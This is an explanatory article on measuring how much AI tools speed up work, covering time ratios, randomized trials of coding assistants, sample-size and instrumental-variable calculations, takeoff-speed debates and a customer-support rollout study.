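# Measuring how much AI helps at work: randomized uplift studies, task-completion measures and the search for step changes

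## What uplift and task completion mean, and what a step change would look like

Researchers measure how useful AI systems are at work in two main ways. In an uplift study, they compare people working with an AI system to people working without one. The difference in speed, output or quality is the *uplift*. In a task-completion test, they give a task to an *agent* and check whether it finishes without human help. An agent is an AI model with tools and the freedom to take many steps on its own towards a goal. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, does both kinds of work, partly because it wants to know how much AI tools speed up AI research itself.

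Uplift and task-completion results can diverge. A program that suggests the next line of code completes no task on its own, but a programmer may work faster with it. An agent may finish in ten minutes a task that would take a person a day, yet save no time because the person then spends a day checking the result, or because nobody needed the task done. A rise in one measure is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

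### Time ratio and speed-up

Most uplift figures compare how long a task takes with and without AI, but they come in several forms that are easy to confuse. The *time ratio* is the time with AI divided by the time without it, so a ratio below 1 means the work goes faster with AI and a ratio above 1 means it goes slower. The *speed-up* is the inverse, so a time ratio of 0.5 is a speed-up of 2x. Many papers report the *percentage change* in time, which is the time ratio minus 1, expressed as a percentage.

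Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, use that third figure. In their trial, which METR ran in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when experienced programmers could use AI. That is a time ratio of 1.19 and a speed-up of 1/1.19, or 0.84x, which means the programmers worked at 84% of their normal pace. They label negative values "speedup", which they acknowledge in a footnote is a mild abuse of language, since speed is a rate and the quantity is a change in time. METR (2026) used the same convention in an update on a second trial, reporting "a speedup of -18%" for the programmers who had also taken part in the first. This means that tasks took 18% less time, a time ratio of 0.82 and a speed-up of 1.22x, though a newcomer could easily read it as a slowdown.

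| Change in time | Time ratio | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84x |
| 18% less | 0.82 | 1.22x |
| 50% less | 0.50 | 2x |
| 80% less | 0.20 | 5x |
| 90% less | 0.10 | 10x |

Near the bottom of the table, large differences in speed appear as small differences in the percentage of time saved. Going from 80% to 90% less time doubles the speed. The phrase "50% faster" is even more confusing, because some writers use it to mean a 1.5x speed-up and others to mean half the time.

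Averaging ratios can also give contradictory results. Suppose AI halves the time for one task and doubles it for another. The two time ratios, 0.5 and 2, average 1.25, which looks like a slowdown, but the two speed-ups, 2 and 0.5, also average 1.25, which looks like a gain. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1 in both cases, meaning no effect. This is one reason to analyze the logarithm of the time, as Becker and colleagues do.

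### Uplift on which tasks?

The question "how much faster does AI make you?" has more than one right answer, because people change what they do once a tool makes some tasks faster. In a note on this kind of substitution, METR (2026) separates three quantities, each of which compares work with and without AI. Uplift on old tasks compares the time needed for the work a person did before AI. Uplift on new tasks compares the time needed for the work the same person chooses now. Uplift in value compares how much worthwhile work the person produces.

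METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day producing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a code base), each of which takes an hour. AI doubles the speed of pull requests but doesn't speed up documents. With AI, the same work takes 4 + 2 = 6 hours, an uplift of 33% (8/6). But the engineer still works eight hours and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50% (12/8). The uplift in value is between these two figures and depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, one of METR's assumptions, the uplift is about 41%.

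The gap widens quickly as the AI gets better at one thing. If a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour after, and the formula for value stays the same, the three answers for the same engineer are 67%, 124% and 200%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an afternoon may truthfully report an enormous speed-up on something that hardly mattered to the project.

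The ordering (old tasks lowest, new tasks highest, value between them) depends on people dividing their time sensibly and knowing where AI helps them. METR admits that these conditions can fail badly enough in practice to reverse the ordering.

A similar caution applies to any speed-up measured only on tasks where someone used AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven METR technical staff saved time by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13 on work they did with the coding agent Claude Code, but suggests that their true productivity gain was substantially lower. Part of the gap arises because the estimate leaves out work done without AI. If AI makes a quarter of the week's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the week's work takes 0.75 + 0.025 = 0.775 of the old time, an overall speed-up of about 1.3x.

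### Why researchers flip a coin

Suppose a programmer uses AI for small fixes, which take an hour each, and works without it on difficult redesigns, which take three. Anyone comparing the times would conclude that AI makes work three times faster, even if it had no effect. This is a *selection effect*, in which the tasks (or people) in the two groups differ in ways unrelated to the tool.

Random assignment removes this problem. The researchers first collect the tasks, then randomly choose which ones the person may do with AI. Small fixes and redesigns fall into both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so does everything else that might matter, including things nobody thought to record. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in whether AI was allowed. The tasks need to be defined before assignment because people who already know whether they have AI may divide the work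 differently, which could raise the count of finished tasks without any more work being done. In most such trials, a person who may use AI is free to ignore it, so random assignment isolates the effect of *allowing* AI rather than using it.

METR (2026), in a report on a survey of technical workers, compares trials with the alternatives. Records of everyday AI use are plentiful and cheap, but they are full of selection effects. Surveys are also cheap and can address questions that no experiment could, but people are poor at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks on which developers score their models, are easy to rerun, but a common worry is that they overstate how well the models perform in real use. Trials give the cleanest comparison but cost the most, and the cost may rise as AI improves because somebody has to be paid to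 do the same work more slowly, without AI.

### What a confidence interval covers

Even when a coin flip assigns each of a few hundred tasks, one group may by chance get more of the hard ones. Researchers allow for this by reporting a range around their estimate, usually a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated the range the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true effect. People often read this as a 95% chance that the true effect lies inside one particular range, which isn't strictly correct but does little harm for everyday purposes.

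For the early 2025 trial, METR gives an interval from 2% to 39% longer, or time ratios of 1.02 to 1.39. The whole range lies above 1, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the slowdown. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the range runs from a delay too small to notice to one that would seriously disrupt a schedule. For the returning programmers in the second trial, the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. Expressed as speed-ups, that is 1.61x to 0.92x, a range that includes a large gain, no effect and a small loss.

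The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. If programmers keep tasks they would hate to do without AI out of the trial, every repetition will be wrong in the same direction, and a bigger sample will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. METR calls the results of its second trial unreliable largely for this reason.

### What it means for an agent to finish a task

Task-completion tests avoid having to find people willing to work without AI, since the agent works alone. The tester needs a set of tasks, a rule for what counts as success, and usually a *human baseline*, the time a skilled person needs for each task. METR uses these to calculate a *time horizon*, the task length, measured in human time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate such as 50%.

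The length of the tasks an agent can complete is not a measure of the time it saves. METR writes that coding agents can now complete some software projects that would take a person days to weeks, and cites as evidence MirrorCode, a set of tasks in which an agent reproduces an existing piece of software. It adds that these tasks may not represent software engineering in general. An agent rebuilding a known program has a precise target, while most paid work has a vaguer specification and involves people who have to accept the result. Such a project can also be a Cadillac task, one that would take a person weeks but has little value to anyone.

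### Why some people expect a leap

Interest in sudden jumps comes largely from an older argument about how advanced AI will arrive. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that change will be gradual because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and it will already be nearly as useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt transition, responded in a chat with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He objected that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. He also argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, broke the trend in Go performance while adding little to existing methods, and that a nuclear pile behaves very differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. Christiano had asked for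 historical cases of such a "secret sauce" and thought them uncommon. Yudkowsky offered several, starting with humans and chimpanzees. The disagreement is one of degree, at least for Christiano, who still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Both men were arguing about AI that transforms the world economy, and neither position yields a forecast for a trial with programmers. The narrower question is whether AI abruptly becomes more useful at work when it gains some missing ability, such as reasoning through a long problem or using tools reliably. Yudkowsky's point that smooth progress in the technology need not produce smooth progress in ability, or in ability's effects on the world, applies here too. If an agent's error rate falls steadily, its user may at some point stop checking every line, and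 the time saved could then jump without any unusual change in test scores.

### Three shapes on a logarithmic chart

On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the rise from 10 to 20 is as tall as the rise from 100 to 200. Anything that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line. The invented figures below could be the length, in minutes, of the longest task an agent can finish, measured once a year.

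| Year | Steady growth | Step change | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 320 | 160 |
| 5 | 160 | 640 | 640 |
| 6 | 320 | 1,280 | 2,560 |

With steady exponential growth, the figure doubles every year. In the *step change*, it rises eightfold in year 4 and then goes back to doubling, so it stays four times higher than the steady trend. In the *slope change*, it quadruples every year from year 4, so the gap above the steady trend keeps growing. On an ordinary chart with a linear scale, even steady growth can seem to shoot upwards at the end. The step change and the slope change both reach 640 in year 5, so somebody who measured only in years 3 and 5 could not tell them apart.

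### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years early it came. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how many years of progress the new point represents at the earlier rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Its example is a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units represents 100 years of progress but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, one counts doublings instead. The step in the table is three doublings in a year when one was expected, a discontinuity of two years. The slope change produces a one-year discontinuity in year 4 and another in year 5. AI Impacts generally accepts a faster trend after two such surprises in a row, so it would judge year 6 against the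 new rate and find no discontinuity.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. These thresholds suit ships and bridges better than AI. If a quantity doubles every year, ten years of progress is a factor of 1,024, so even a hundredfold jump overnight would equal 6.6 years. A jump can therefore miss the ten-year threshold and still matter a great deal to the people using the technology. This affects how to read two findings in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which found no jump of more than ten years for AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012, or for the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's earlier trend was based on two years of competition results.

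Across the whole collection, 20 of 38 trends contained at least one substantial jump. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain one, so they treat that share as roughly an upper limit. Whether a jump appears also depends on the curve used for the trend. Royal Navy ships show eleven jumps in tonnage against a linear or exponential trend, but none of more than ten years against a hyperbolic one, which accelerates faster than an exponential. For this reason, AI Impacts keeps a separate label, "robust", for jumps that a researcher judges to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. The result also depends on which quantity is measured. Nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but weaker evidence shows no clear advance in cost-effectiveness.

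The same records also include changes in slope. Book production in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and shortly after the invention of the printing press it was doubling every 43. A superconducting material found in 1987 produced both a jump and a change in slope. It raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the rate itself rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year.

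## Deciding who or what gets the AI: trials with programmers

A trial can randomize which people may use AI, which tasks people may use it on, or which teams get it. The choice affects how much chance variation the trial has to average out and how easily the effects of AI spread from one group to the other.

### People, tasks or teams

The simplest option is to assign each programmer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. This gives those with AI time to learn the tool and reorganize their work around it. But programmers differ so much in speed that an effect of 20% is hard to detect. When 96 Google engineers attempted the same task in 2024, they spent between 4 and 271 minutes on it.

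Assigning tasks, as METR does, removes much of this variation, because each programmer's work with AI is compared with their own work without it. Such trials can use few people. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes one with only 24 participants, each of whom did three Python tasks: one with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, one with a chat assistant and one with ordinary web search. But what people learn on one task carries over to the next. A programmer who has an AI explain an unfamiliar library on Monday still understands it on Tuesday, when random assignment rules out AI, so the trial understates how much the tool helped. Assignment by task also misses effects that build up over months, such as a loss of skill.

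Teams are the natural unit to randomize when colleagues affect each other's work. If programmers with AI send out more code for review, teammates without AI may lose time reviewing it. A comparison within the team then exaggerates the benefit, because the group without AI has slowed down. If the programmers with AI instead solve their teammates' problems, the comparison understates the benefit. Assigning whole teams keeps both effects inside one group, but it requires a larger sample because teammates' results tend to be similar. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the team size and r is the correlation between teammates' results. With teams of six and a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 1.5 times as many people.

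A company that refuses to deny anyone a tool can still randomize the order in which teams receive it. Managers accept this more readily, but the comparison ends when the last team gets access.

### Set tasks and people's own work

The researcher also has to choose what work participants do. If everyone does the same set task, differences between tasks can't affect the comparison, and automatic tests can show when the work is finished. But the result may depend heavily on whether that task suits the AI. Studying people's own work avoids this problem but requires a measure of output that makes sense across thousands of different tasks.

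Three studies from the early years of AI coding tools tested programmers in increasingly realistic settings. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, gave freelancers a small programming exercise. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, built a task to resemble ordinary work at Google. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed experiments at three companies where developers did their normal jobs.

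| | Peng and colleagues | Paradis and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 95 freelancers | 96 Google engineers | 4,867 developers at three companies |
| Unit of assignment | People | People | People at two companies, teams at two |
| Work | A simple web server in JavaScript | A logging service in C++ | Their own |
| Tool | Copilot, 2022 | Three in-house features, 2024 | Copilot, 2022–23 |
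| Result | 55.8% less time | 21% less time | 26% more pull requests |
| 95% interval | 21% to 89% less | 40% less to 3% more | 6% to 46% more |

All of these tools are now old. Borg and colleagues sort coding assistants into three generations: completion tools, chat assistants and autonomous agents. The Copilot trials tested the first generation, and Google's features went only slightly further, completing code, adjusting pasted code to its new surroundings and editing a selected passage on request. The results are evidence about those products, but the trial designs are less dated.

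Peng and colleagues recruited programmers through the freelancing platform Upwork in May and June 2022 and asked them to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. They timed each participant from opening the assignment until the code first passed all twelve tests. Participants averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. That is a 55.8% reduction in time, or a speed-up of 2.26x, with an interval from 1.27x to about 9x. This result is the source of the widely repeated claim that Copilot makes programmers "55.8% faster", which confuses the reduction in time with the increase in speed.

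Those averages cover only the people who finished, 35 of the 45 assigned to Copilot and 35 of the 50 in the other group. Randomization balanced the groups at the start, but the finishers may not be comparable. If Copilot helped some slow programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times raise the Copilot average and the trial understates the benefit. Other patterns of dropping out could make it overstate the benefit. Five people in the Copilot group started without the tool because they never completed the sign-up. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had little reason to care about anything the tests did not check. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

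Paradis and colleagues adapted the same exercise to be more like work at a large company. Participants received ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that logged messages to Google's internal storage, then update the build and test files. Every participant had worked at Google for at least a year and took the same training in the AI features before learning which group they were in. The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes, and those without it averaged 114.

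This trial also shows how chance can make the groups in a small sample unequal. In the AI group, 44% of the engineers said they coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and such engineers were about a third faster regardless of AI. Without adjustment for this difference, the estimated reduction in time is about 26%. Adjusting for it, along with seniority and experience of AI tools, lowers the estimate to 21%, with an interval that includes no effect (p = 0.086, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if AI had no effect). The abstract calls the reduction significant, which is true of the unadjusted estimate but not of the 21%.

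Paradis and colleagues think the freelancers gained so much more than the Google engineers mainly because freelancers vary more in skill and experience. The task may also have mattered, since Copilot was trained on public code, which includes many web servers, whereas Google's internal storage system is not public. Because the two trials differ in people, task and tool, nobody can separate these explanations. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, every later study that extended the Copilot result to a broader population also found a smaller effect.

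### How many people or tasks a trial needs

A simple formula shows what a trial of a given size can detect. For each of two equal groups, the required number of people or tasks is about

n = 16s²/d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of task time, which measures how widely times vary. The logarithm of the speed-up the researcher wants to detect is d. If s is 1, about two thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the typical one.

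The 16 comes from the standard error, or typical chance error, of the difference between two group averages, which is s√(2/n). A result counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of passing that threshold, which requires a true effect another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8s√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7s²/d², which rounds up to 16s²/d².

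A speed-up of 1.2x has a logarithm of 0.182, so with s = 1 the trial needs 16/0.033, or about 480 tasks per group. For a speed-up of 2x, the logarithm is 0.693 and 33 tasks per group are enough. The last column below uses s = 0.69, the spread that Paradis and colleagues measured when everyone did the same task.

| Speed-up to detect | Per group, s = 1 | Per group, s = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1,760 | 840 |
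| 1.2x | 480 | 230 |
| 1.5x | 97 | 46 |
| 2x | 33 | 16 |

The required sample size depends as much on the spread, s, as on the size of the effect. Halving s cuts the required sample to a quarter, which is the main statistical argument for using set tasks and for comparing programmers with themselves. But the formula assumes that every observation is independent. Ten tasks from each of 48 people may not count as 480 independent observations, especially if AI helps some people much more than others.

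Small trials can therefore reliably detect only large changes. With 48 engineers per group and a spread of 0.69, the Google trial had an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of about 1.5x. Its estimate of 21% less time is a speed-up of 1.27x, which it had only about a 40% chance of detecting. Paradis and colleagues describe the study as adequately powered for its main effect, which would be right if Google's tools had helped as much as Copilot helped the freelancers.

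In a trial of that size, an estimated speed-up has to reach roughly 1.32x to be statistically significant. If the true speed-up is 1.2x, every significant result in favor of AI will overstate it. When journals and companies prefer to publicize significant results, a collection of small trials will make the tools look more effective than they are.

Such trials may well be too small to detect typical effects. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found an average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations. Detecting a gain that size takes about 147 people per group, three times as many as the Google trial had.

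### Being offered a tool and using it

Large field experiments ought to solve the problem of sample size, but participants can ignore the tool. In September 2022, Microsoft emailed a random half of 1,746 developers that they could sign up for Copilot. Two weeks later, 8.5% had signed up. Reminders the following February raised the share to 42.5% within two weeks. By April, developers in the other group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access, so Microsoft ended the experiment early. At the consulting company Accenture, which added a training session and asked managers to encourage use, take-up leveled off at a little over 60%.

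One way to analyze such a trial is to compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. Statisticians call the difference the *intention-to-treat* effect. This comparison keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned, and a manager can use it to estimate what would happen if the company made Copilot available. Across Microsoft and Accenture, Cui and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the number of pull requests by 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

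A developer deciding whether to use Copilot wants to know the effect of using it. Comparing users with non-users brings back the selection effect that randomization removed. At Accenture, tracking developers before and after they adopted Copilot gives an increase of 53%, while the estimate based on random assignment is 18%. At Microsoft, the before-and-after comparison seems to underestimate the effect, giving 8% where the experiment gives 27%.

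Cui and colleagues use the coin flip as an *instrument*, something random that changes how many people use the tool and affects output in no other way. The basic calculation is a division:

effect of use = effect of the offer / difference in take-up

If offering people a tool raises their average output by 5% and a quarter of them use it, those users must have gained 20%, because the rest gained nothing. During the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%. Average take-up over that period works out at about 18%, so using the tool raised pull requests by 22%.

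The method assumes that the offer affects developers' work only by getting them to use Copilot. Accenture's training session and encouragement from managers could undermine that assumption if they motivated people who never used it. The estimate also applies only to people who used Copilot because of the offer, and they may differ from everyone else. They may be enthusiasts who gain more than average, or people who respond to a company email because they write the least code. Between 30% and 40% of the developers never tried Copilot during the experiments, so the trials can't show how it would have affected them.

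Dividing the average effect by take-up adds no evidence, because it enlarges the standard error along with the estimate. Microsoft's estimate of 22% has a standard error of 22 percentage points. A trial with low take-up therefore needs a much larger sample. If a share p of the group uses the tool, the average effect shrinks to p times its size and the required sample grows by a factor of 1/p². At 50% take-up the trial needs four times as many people as at full take-up, and at 8.5%, the take-up in Microsoft's first two weeks, it would need about 138 times as many.

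To recover some precision, Cui and colleagues give more weight to periods in which take-up differed most between the groups, then combine the companies' estimates, weighting each by its precision. Their headline estimate is 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points. Without the weighting by period, the combined estimate is 19% with a standard error of 15, which is compatible with no effect. The weighting is defensible, since weeks in which hardly anyone used Copilot provide little information about its effect. But readers have to trust the choice, because the companies ran the experiments for their own purposes and nobody preregistered an analysis plan.

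| Company | Developers | More pull requests | Standard error (points) | Share of combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | 13 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | 19 | 30% |
| Anonymous manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% | 43 | 6% |

Most of the 4,867 developers worked for the manufacturer, but its experiment added very little information because it randomized only the dates of access, and everyone had Copilot within about six weeks. Accenture's experiment was a tenth of the size but contributed five times as much information. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial showed a decrease of 39%, but the standard error was 37 percentage points and the records of who used the tool were incomplete. Including it lowers the combined increase to 21%.

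These trials provide even weaker evidence about who benefits most. Cui and colleagues report larger gains for newer employees at Microsoft, with 39% more pull requests against 13% for longer-serving ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Peng and colleagues also saw more benefit for less experienced programmers, while in the Google data senior engineers appeared to benefit slightly more. This uncertainty is expected, because the difference in effect between two halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people.

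### What programmers learn and what they leave behind

More recent randomized trials have looked at effects that timing the task would miss. Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI is harder for somebody else to maintain. Their late 2024 study had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some of them with an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

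The second group worked about as quickly whether the code they received had been written with or without AI, and the quality of their own additions did not differ significantly either. Any advantage or disadvantage was probably small, though this is highly uncertain. The programmers who inherited the code were randomly assigned to one kind or the other, but the comparison in the first phase was observational. If the programmers who used AI were better or worse to begin with, the code they handed over would have reflected that. For the same reason, the 31% lower median time among AI users in the first phase is less reliable than a randomized result.

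*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic's research fellowship, tested what programmers learn when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people, more than half with at least seven years of coding experience, to do two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. After up to 35 minutes of programming, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

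The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives the averages as 50% and 67%, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. The AI group was not significantly faster, and some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. But with 26 people per group, and assuming times varied as much as they did at Google, the trial would reliably detect only a speed-up of about 1.7x or more, so it could have missed a smaller but useful one.

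Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of working with the assistant. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% across the patterns in which participants asked for explanations or questioned the code they received, and from 24% to 39% across those in which they relied on the assistant to write or fix their code. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the trial randomly assigned only who had the assistant, and participants chose how to use it. More curious or more capable programmers may ask better questions and also do better on quizzes, so the scores don't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Testing that would require a trial that assigns people to ways of using AI.

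The effect on learning probably varies between settings. The same paper describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which access to an assistant *raised* scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations.

### The missing trials of coding agents

None of these experiments tested agents. METR's second trial comes closest to a randomized test of current tools, but programmers withheld tasks from it. Borg and colleagues call for controlled experiments on agents. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in 35 surveys of people who use coding assistants.

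The existing evidence is often striking and hard to interpret. In *One Developer Is All You Need*, Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues (2026) report that an engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco, working with four AI agents, took nine weeks to finish a project that the bank had planned as eighteen weeks of work for a team of four. Taken literally, that is an eightfold gain in output per person. But the comparison is with a plan, and no second team built the same product without agents. The engineer had four years' experience with the bank's systems and also collected the study's data.

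Counts from code repositories provide plenty of data but no comparison group. Li and colleagues find that vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, went from 38 accepted pull requests a month in 2023 to an average of 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. Over the same years, the number of contributors grew by about ten every month, as one would expect of popular software in a booming field. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase in pull requests came from AI agents.

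## Deciding what to count: customer support and consulting

Counting pull requests gives a one-line fix the same weight as a major new feature, so a tool can raise the count without improving the software. Customer support has a better unit because a worker either solves the customer's problem or doesn't, and many companies record how many problems each worker solves per hour. Management consultants produce little that anyone can usefully count, so someone has to read their work and judge it.

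### Issues resolved per hour

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, mainly because problems took that long to diagnose.

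The company bought an assistant that ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It suggested replies during chats and linked to the company's technical documents. Its developer had trained it on past chats labeled by outcome, giving extra weight to the best workers' chats. Only the support workers saw the suggestions, and they could edit or ignore them. On average, they followed 38% of the suggestions.

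The main outcome was the number of issues a worker resolved per hour, but the company's records contained several others.

| Outcome | Before AI | Change with AI | In percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 | 15% more |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 | 8.5% less |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 | 15% more |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points | 1.6% more, not significant |
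| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.12 points | No meaningful change |

The net promoter score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the worker, minus the percentage who would not.

Issues resolved per hour roughly equal the number of chats per hour times the share resolved (2.4 × 0.82 = 1.97), so nearly all of the improvement came from getting through more chats. Timing the chats would have missed part of it, because an 8.5% fall in chat length is a speed-up of only 1.09x. The rest came from handling more chats at once. Before AI, 2.4 chats of 43 minutes came to 103 minutes of chat per working hour, or about 1.7 chats open at a time. With AI, the same calculation gives about 1.8.

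The data on resolved issues cover fewer workers than the data on chat length, because some of the outsourcing firms that employed them didn't record quality consistently.

### Late adopters as the comparison group

Access to the assistant was not randomized. Two employees of its developer ran all the training, in three-hour sessions, and the company had a limited budget. Managers chose who attended each session and tended to split up teams so that customers wouldn't notice the absences. The share of the average team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021.

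Economists call this a *staggered rollout*. The workers still waiting for the tool show roughly what would have happened to everyone without it. Suppose Ana gets the assistant in November and goes from resolving 2.0 issues an hour to 2.5. Ben, who won't get it until February, goes from 1.8 to 2.0 over the same weeks, perhaps because the company fixed a bug. Ana gained 0.5 and Ben gained 0.2, so the estimated effect of the assistant is 0.3. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, compares only the changes, so Ana's higher starting rate doesn't affect the estimate.

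Brynjolfsson and colleagues do the same for thousands of workers with a regression:

issues per hour = worker effect + month effect + β × access + tenure effect + error

The worker effect accounts for lasting differences between people, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects everyone at once, such as tax season. Access is 1 in the months when a worker has the assistant and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of having the assistant.

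These adjustments substantially lower the estimated gain. Workers who had the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour and workers who never got it resolved 1.7, a gap of 47%. But the first group was already resolving 2.0 before it got the assistant. Adjusting only for month and location gives an estimated gain of 24%. Comparing workers with their own past and adjusting for time in the job lowers it to 15%. Time in the job matters because new workers improve even without AI, from about 1.8 issues an hour to 2.5 over their first eight to ten months.

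The method assumes that early and late adopters would have improved at the same rate without the tool, an assumption that random assignment would make unnecessary. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed the same trend before adoption, but they can't observe how the early adopters would have done afterwards without the tool. If managers sent people for training just as they were about to improve, the estimate would be too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also ran the analysis using the date when the first person in a worker's team got access, which depends less on the individual. The effects on chat length and chats per hour barely changed, but the effect on issues resolved rose from 0.30 to 0.55 an hour, or 28%. So managers' choices about whom to train first probably didn't inflate the 15% estimate, though the gap between the two estimates shows how much the result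 can depend on the method.

The simplest form of the regression also uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. If the early adopters are still improving with the tool, the late adopters' gain looks too small. Newer statistical methods avoid these comparisons and give similar results here.

The company had run a small randomized pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020. The researchers had no information on the pilot's control group, so they could only compare the workers who got the assistant with all the others who didn't. That comparison shows a similar effect on productivity, but it isn't randomized.

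### A jump at adoption is not a jump in AI

Productivity rose in the first month after a worker got the assistant, rose slightly more in the second and then stayed level. On a chart centered on the adoption date, the effect of going from no assistant to this one looks like a step change. That is different from a step change in what AI can do.

Suppose an assistant would have raised a company's output by 5% in 2018, 10% in 2019 and 15% in 2020, but the company didn't buy it until 2020. The company would record a sudden 15% gain because of when it bought the assistant, even though the technology had improved steadily.

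Conversely, sudden gains by individual workers can look like gradual progress in a company's average. If each worker gains 15% on the day they get access, and the share of workers with access rises from 5% to 70% over three months, the average gain rises from under 1% to about 10.5%.

The rollout provides a weak test of whether the assistant got better. Workers who joined later received a more recently updated version, and their first-month gains were about the same as those of earlier workers. This comparison covers only updates to one product over a short period, so researchers would need trials that vary the model to learn how uplift changes as AI improves.

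### Who gains, and what happens when the tool breaks

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the assistant. The lowest fifth then resolved 36% more issues per hour. The highest fifth showed no significant change in issues per hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Workers in their first month gained about 0.7 issues an hour, while those with more than a year in the job had no detectable gain. New workers who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 issues an hour after two months.

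The average of 15% therefore depends on who happened to work there. Industry estimates suggest that 60% of contact-center workers leave each year, so this kind of company always has plenty of novices. One that employed only veterans could install the same assistant and measure almost no benefit. (The figures of 14% on average and 34% for novices, which still circulate, are from the 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The numbers here are from the version of November 2024.)

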